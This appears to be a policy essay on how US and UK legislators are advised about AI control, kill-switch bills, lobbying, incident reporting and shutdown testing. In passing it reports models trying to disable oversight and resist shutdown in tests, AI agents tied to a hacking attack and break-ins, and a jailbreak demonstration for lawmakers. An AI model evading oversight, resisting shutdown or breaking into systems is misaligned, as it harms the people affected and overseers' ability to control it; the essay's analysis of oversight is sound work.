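The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models that companies volunteer. Congress's January 2026 spending package allowed it up to $10 million, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A month later, four senators from both parties introduced a bill on AI standards, the US Senate's *S. 3952* (2026). CAISI has not yet finished its security standards for agents, according to the opinion article in CyberScoop. Its author wants Congress to reject the kill-switch bill outright and, once those standards exist, turn to measures such as mandatory red-teaming and clear liability rules.

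CAISI's staff have seen models that few other officials have seen. But they work for the department that ordered Anthropic to restrict two models in June, so a legislator judging whether that order was justified would also need advice from outside the department.

Britain's AI Security Institute is in a similar position because it belongs to a government department and advises ministers. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan describes its role as building an evidence base on the risks of very advanced AI. Legislators still have to decide what the law should be. During a House of Lords exchange in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, one member quoted the institute's worst-case warning of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" and asked for international safety controls. The minister responding said the government took the institute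 very seriously, then defended regulating most AI where people use it.

Parliament's own adviser, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, writes short, impartial briefings that outside experts review. It published an introduction to AI in December 2023. Like its American counterparts, it doesn't campaign for policies, so a member who wants an amendment drafted will probably look elsewhere.

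### Fellows, and who pays them

Fellowships bring expertise into an office for a year or so without using its staff budget. TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains conservative staff who are already in their jobs. It also helps run a network for more senior policymakers that takes them to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

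The dispute over funding concerns two sets of funders. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for Horizon fellows. Critics said this steered Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms. That December Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies had helped to pay for a different group of AI fellows in the Senate. Open Philanthropy's funding might make a legislator's office too worried about losing control of AI, while the companies' funding might make it too trusting.

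Nobody appears to have compared the work of offices that had fellows with that of similar offices that did not, so both suspicions remain untested. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thinks the fellowships do more good than harm, but he asks why Congress relies on private money for "brain power" when "the legislative branch can just hire it itself."

### Campaign groups

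ControlAI, which worked with Sobel on his amendment, publishes unusually detailed figures about its lobbying. By May 2026, 125 members of British legislatures, 93 of them at Westminster, had signed its statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that about 48.5 per cent of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Its two writers disclose that they belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI.

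That rate is high, but politicians who accept a meeting about extinction may already be open to the idea. It also measures signatures rather than understanding. Emails seem to have worked much less well. Supporters sent more than 10,000, which according to the article led to five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

The meetings seem to have taught some members, accurately, that no engineer programs a model to deceive people or resist shutdown. ControlAI's adviser García Martínez recalls in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn this. But the same account treats it as settled that nobody can develop superintelligence safely, which many researchers dispute. An adviser seeking a ban has little reason to mention that clear instructions ended most of the resistance in Google DeepMind's tests.

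One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now suggests practical steps earlier in the conversation. A kill-switch amendment is a convenient answer to that question because one member can propose it and explain it in a sentence.

The group has also briefed staff at more than 90 congressional offices, according to Andrea's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026). In the United States, ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence but does not support halting data centres, so it agrees with only part of Sanders's programme.

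The groups that endorsed the Lieu–Moran bill want different things from it. In the press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network hopes the bill will let American AI "accelerate", while Connor Leahy of ControlAI calls it a step towards dealing with the risk of extinction. Both can support a shutdown switch but would probably disagree about when to use it.

Their accuracy varies too. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, says in the release that models tried to disable their oversight "in controlled testing", a qualification missing from Lieu's statement. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the government could act on a credible risk, but the bill doesn't allow this. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, a notice from Carson's organisation, MacKenzie correctly explains that a serious incident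 must happen before the government can act, so a legislator's aide would learn more from that summary than from Carson's quotation.

### What the companies spend and what they want

Transformer reports that Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. These totals cover all the companies' lobbying, including on tax and competition law, but Meta's alone is almost twice what the biotechnology commission's plan would give GAO's technology team each year.

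The sums involved in elections are larger. García Martínez cites plans by technology companies and investors to put up to $200 million into two super PACs before the 2026 midterm elections. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on campaigns but may not give money to candidates. These two oppose politicians they consider unfriendly to AI development. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. Carson, a prominent supporter of the Lieu–Moran bill, helps lead that group and so works with money from a company the bill would regulate.

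The companies can also have an interest in stronger rules. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI announced in September that it would lobby Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. A large developer can afford to comply more easily than a small rival can, and may prefer one federal law to fifty state laws. Its advice could still be good, but legislators should ask how each clause would affect its competitors.

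Much of the companies' advice is private. In April OpenAI and Anthropic gave House committee staff separate classified briefings on their newest models and what these meant for the security of critical infrastructure (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026)). Secrecy lets a company describe a weakness without revealing it to attackers, but it also prevents outside experts from correcting the company.

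In Britain, lgonza counts at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the science and technology department, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. A minister who hears mostly from industry will probably learn much more about the drawbacks of a shutdown than about the case for one. Ministers do have good reasons to meet companies, and the disclosures behind these figures do not cover meetings with ordinary MPs, on whom ControlAI concentrates.

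### Experiments on informing politicians

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a briefing improves legislators' understanding of AI control. Researchers have run good experiments on other subjects.

Jonas Hjort and three colleagues reported in 2021 on two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy studies, valued larger studies more, and changed their beliefs when they saw the findings. In the second, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

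However, a reminder letter is cheap, the evidence for it was clear, and a mayor can order one without a vote. A shutdown law needs hundreds of votes, and no study can yet show how many disasters it would prevent.

Adam Zelizer's experiments took place in an American state legislature, a setting more like Congress. Zelizer randomly chose which legislators would be offered a briefing on particular bills, and the briefings made them more likely to cosponsor those bills. In a 2019 paper, Zelizer found that support also spread to colleagues who had not been briefed. An adviser with time for only twenty meetings might therefore reach more than twenty members, but a mistake could spread in the same way. Cosponsoring a bill also doesn't prove that a legislator understands it.

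Two studies of how politicians with strong views respond to evidence reached different results. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians figures comparing public and private service providers. Many misread the figures in ways that fit their existing attitudes, and giving them more evidence made the bias worse. Nathan Lee presented American state and local policymakers with established expert findings on three contested policies, and their views moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party.

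The difference may lie in how the researchers presented the evidence. The Danish politicians had to interpret numbers themselves, while Lee gave people a conclusion that experts shared. If so, a briefing should be fairly effective at teaching legislators that a developer can't recall downloaded weights, because specialists agree on this. It would probably be less effective at teaching them how likely AI is to escape control, because experts disagree about that.

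Politicians also respond to information about voters and their own reputations. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave half the members of New Mexico's House the results of polling in their own districts on a spending proposal, and those members were more likely to vote as their constituents wished. A misleading poll on off switches could therefore influence votes. Before the 2012 election, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler studied 1,169 state legislators and sent some of them letters warning that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. Recipients were less likely to have their accuracy publicly questioned afterwards, although few legislators in either group were fact-checked.

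A similar test on AI control would be cheap. An organisation planning to brief 200 congressional offices could brief 100 of them first, chosen at random. Before briefing the rest, it could ask all 200 whether shutting down a developer's servers stops downloaded copies of its model. If briefing raised the share of correct answers from 40 to 60 per cent, the test would need about 97 offices in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation. ControlAI has already briefed about that many offices without a comparison group.

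### A committee, a demonstration or an exercise?

The committee that Paul proposed could hear witnesses from several sides and question them for longer than a single hearing allows. Paul told reporters, according to Fox News, that legislating would require hearing from people in the industry. The committee would also need to hear from security engineers, hospital managers and others whom a shutdown would affect.

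General discussions of AI tend to drift away from the question of control. In April 2026 a House subcommittee held a roundtable with company executives, academics and other experts. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes members asking about chatbots and government data, pornographic fakes, military orders, energy use and how to attract AI firms to their districts. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction." Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but urged the government to fund safety research.

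Crane's question was a good one, but a roundtable on everything was too broad to address it properly. Fox News' *Government officials weigh benefits and risks of artificial intelligence* quotes a similar complaint that an earlier congressional report on AI lacked emphasis on "catastrophic risks." Paul's committee would be more useful if it had six months to answer a single question about which systems people can stop, and if it had to publish draft legal language. Congress will also get a report on more advanced AI from a Defense Department committee by 31 January 2027, but that report is about military policy.

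Live demonstrations get members' attention quickly. On 22 April 2026, researchers from a Department of Homeland Security centre let House members try AI models without safeguards. Nickel (2026) reports in *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* that Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

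The session taught members that people can remove a model's safeguards, which matters for open-weight models. But it covered criminals using AI rather than AI escaping control, and the speed of an answer doesn't show that it is correct. A demonstration about shutdown could be less frightening and more informative. An engineer could ask an agent to schedule ten emails, end the agent's run, and let members watch the emails go out anyway. The engineer could then disconnect a laptop from the internet and show that an open-weight model running on it still answers questions.

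Even a briefing of a few minutes can help members of Parliament if they are free to ask what they want. At Britain's Evidence Week in 2026, Oxford researchers prepared briefings of under five minutes on access to advanced AI. In *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament*, Wymes (2026) recalls that few conversations followed the script.

Emergency exercises serve a different purpose, because they make people decide before they know the outcome. A committee could give members only what OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June, when an alert led them to a test run, and ask whether they would stop the run. An hour later, it could tell them that the package store had crashed, and then that a new message board had appeared. Members who chose to continue would understand why a company with a working off switch might not use it. If members stopped the run at once, they would have to say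 how many false alarms they would accept. RAND has run exercises for people playing presidential advisers, and a version for legislators would not need classified information.

### Reports from inside the companies

None of these methods helps much if companies don't share the facts. At an event in August 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, which advises governments and companies, said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient." Arnold called for mandatory incident reports, power to investigate serious cases, more information about the models companies use internally, and a government ready to respond (LawAI, 2026).

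Two bills in Congress already propose versions of the first idea. Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a voluntary reporting system, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, and the department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *AI models are escaping their cages*).

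Moran's deadline would not have brought news of the Hugging Face attack any sooner. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, so its report would have been due on 27 July, six days after it told the public. The deadline would have brought earlier news of the break-ins by Google's models, which the company knew about in July and disclosed in September. The bill might have helped most with the alert on 27 June. If that had counted as a safety incident, a report would have been due on 4 July, four days before the largest episode began. But OpenAI's staff had decided that the activity didn't need stopping, so the company would probably not have reported it as an incident.

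For this reason, Arnold's request for information about internal use is an important addition. A regulator who knew in June that an unreleased, highly persistent model was running hacking tests with its safeguards off could have asked about it without waiting for a report. The regulator would need engineers who could understand the answer. It would also need strong security, because a list of every developer's secret models would be valuable to a spy.

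Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. These auditors could check a company's claims directly, but they may hesitate to embarrass a company that chooses and pays them. Congress could reduce that problem by having a regulator assign the auditor and by requiring at least one shutdown drill that the company's staff do not know about in advance.

### Ten questions to ask about a switch

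Legislators can ask better questions now, without a new office or a new law. The first eight questions in the table are for a company, and the last two are for a bill's sponsor.

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which copies of the model exist, and who holds them? | A dated count that includes research versions, backups and copies at cloud partners, and an admission of any copies the company can't reach |
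| What exactly does your switch stop? | Separate answers for customers' use, internal use and training, and a list of what keeps running, such as jobs already scheduled |
| Who can use it at 3 a.m. on a Sunday? | A named role with a deputy, who can act without asking the chief executive and will not suffer for a false alarm |
| What would make you use it? | Written triggers, a time limit for deciding, and a rule about who may restart the system |
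| How long does it take? | Measured times for noticing a problem, deciding to act and stopping the last copy, not just the first |
| When did you last test it, and what went wrong? | A recent date, a fault that the test found, and the name of an outside observer |
| Can the model reach the controls or change the logs? | Separate equipment, and the results of an attempt to break in |
| What else fails when the model stops? | The hospitals, banks and other services that depend on it, and how each would carry on |
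| What would your bill have changed on 27 June 2026? | The clause that would have applied, who would have had to act, and by when, or an admission that nothing would have changed |
| Which systems does your bill leave out, and why? | A reason for each gap, including downloaded copies, models that never leave the company and models that run abroad |

Legislators get clearer answers when they ask for numbers. Suppose an executive says the company can shut down its model "within minutes." When asked about the last test, the executive says staff stopped 97 per cent of 5,000 running copies in four minutes, which leaves 150. The legislator should then ask where those 150 were, how long they kept running, and whether any could still reach the internet.
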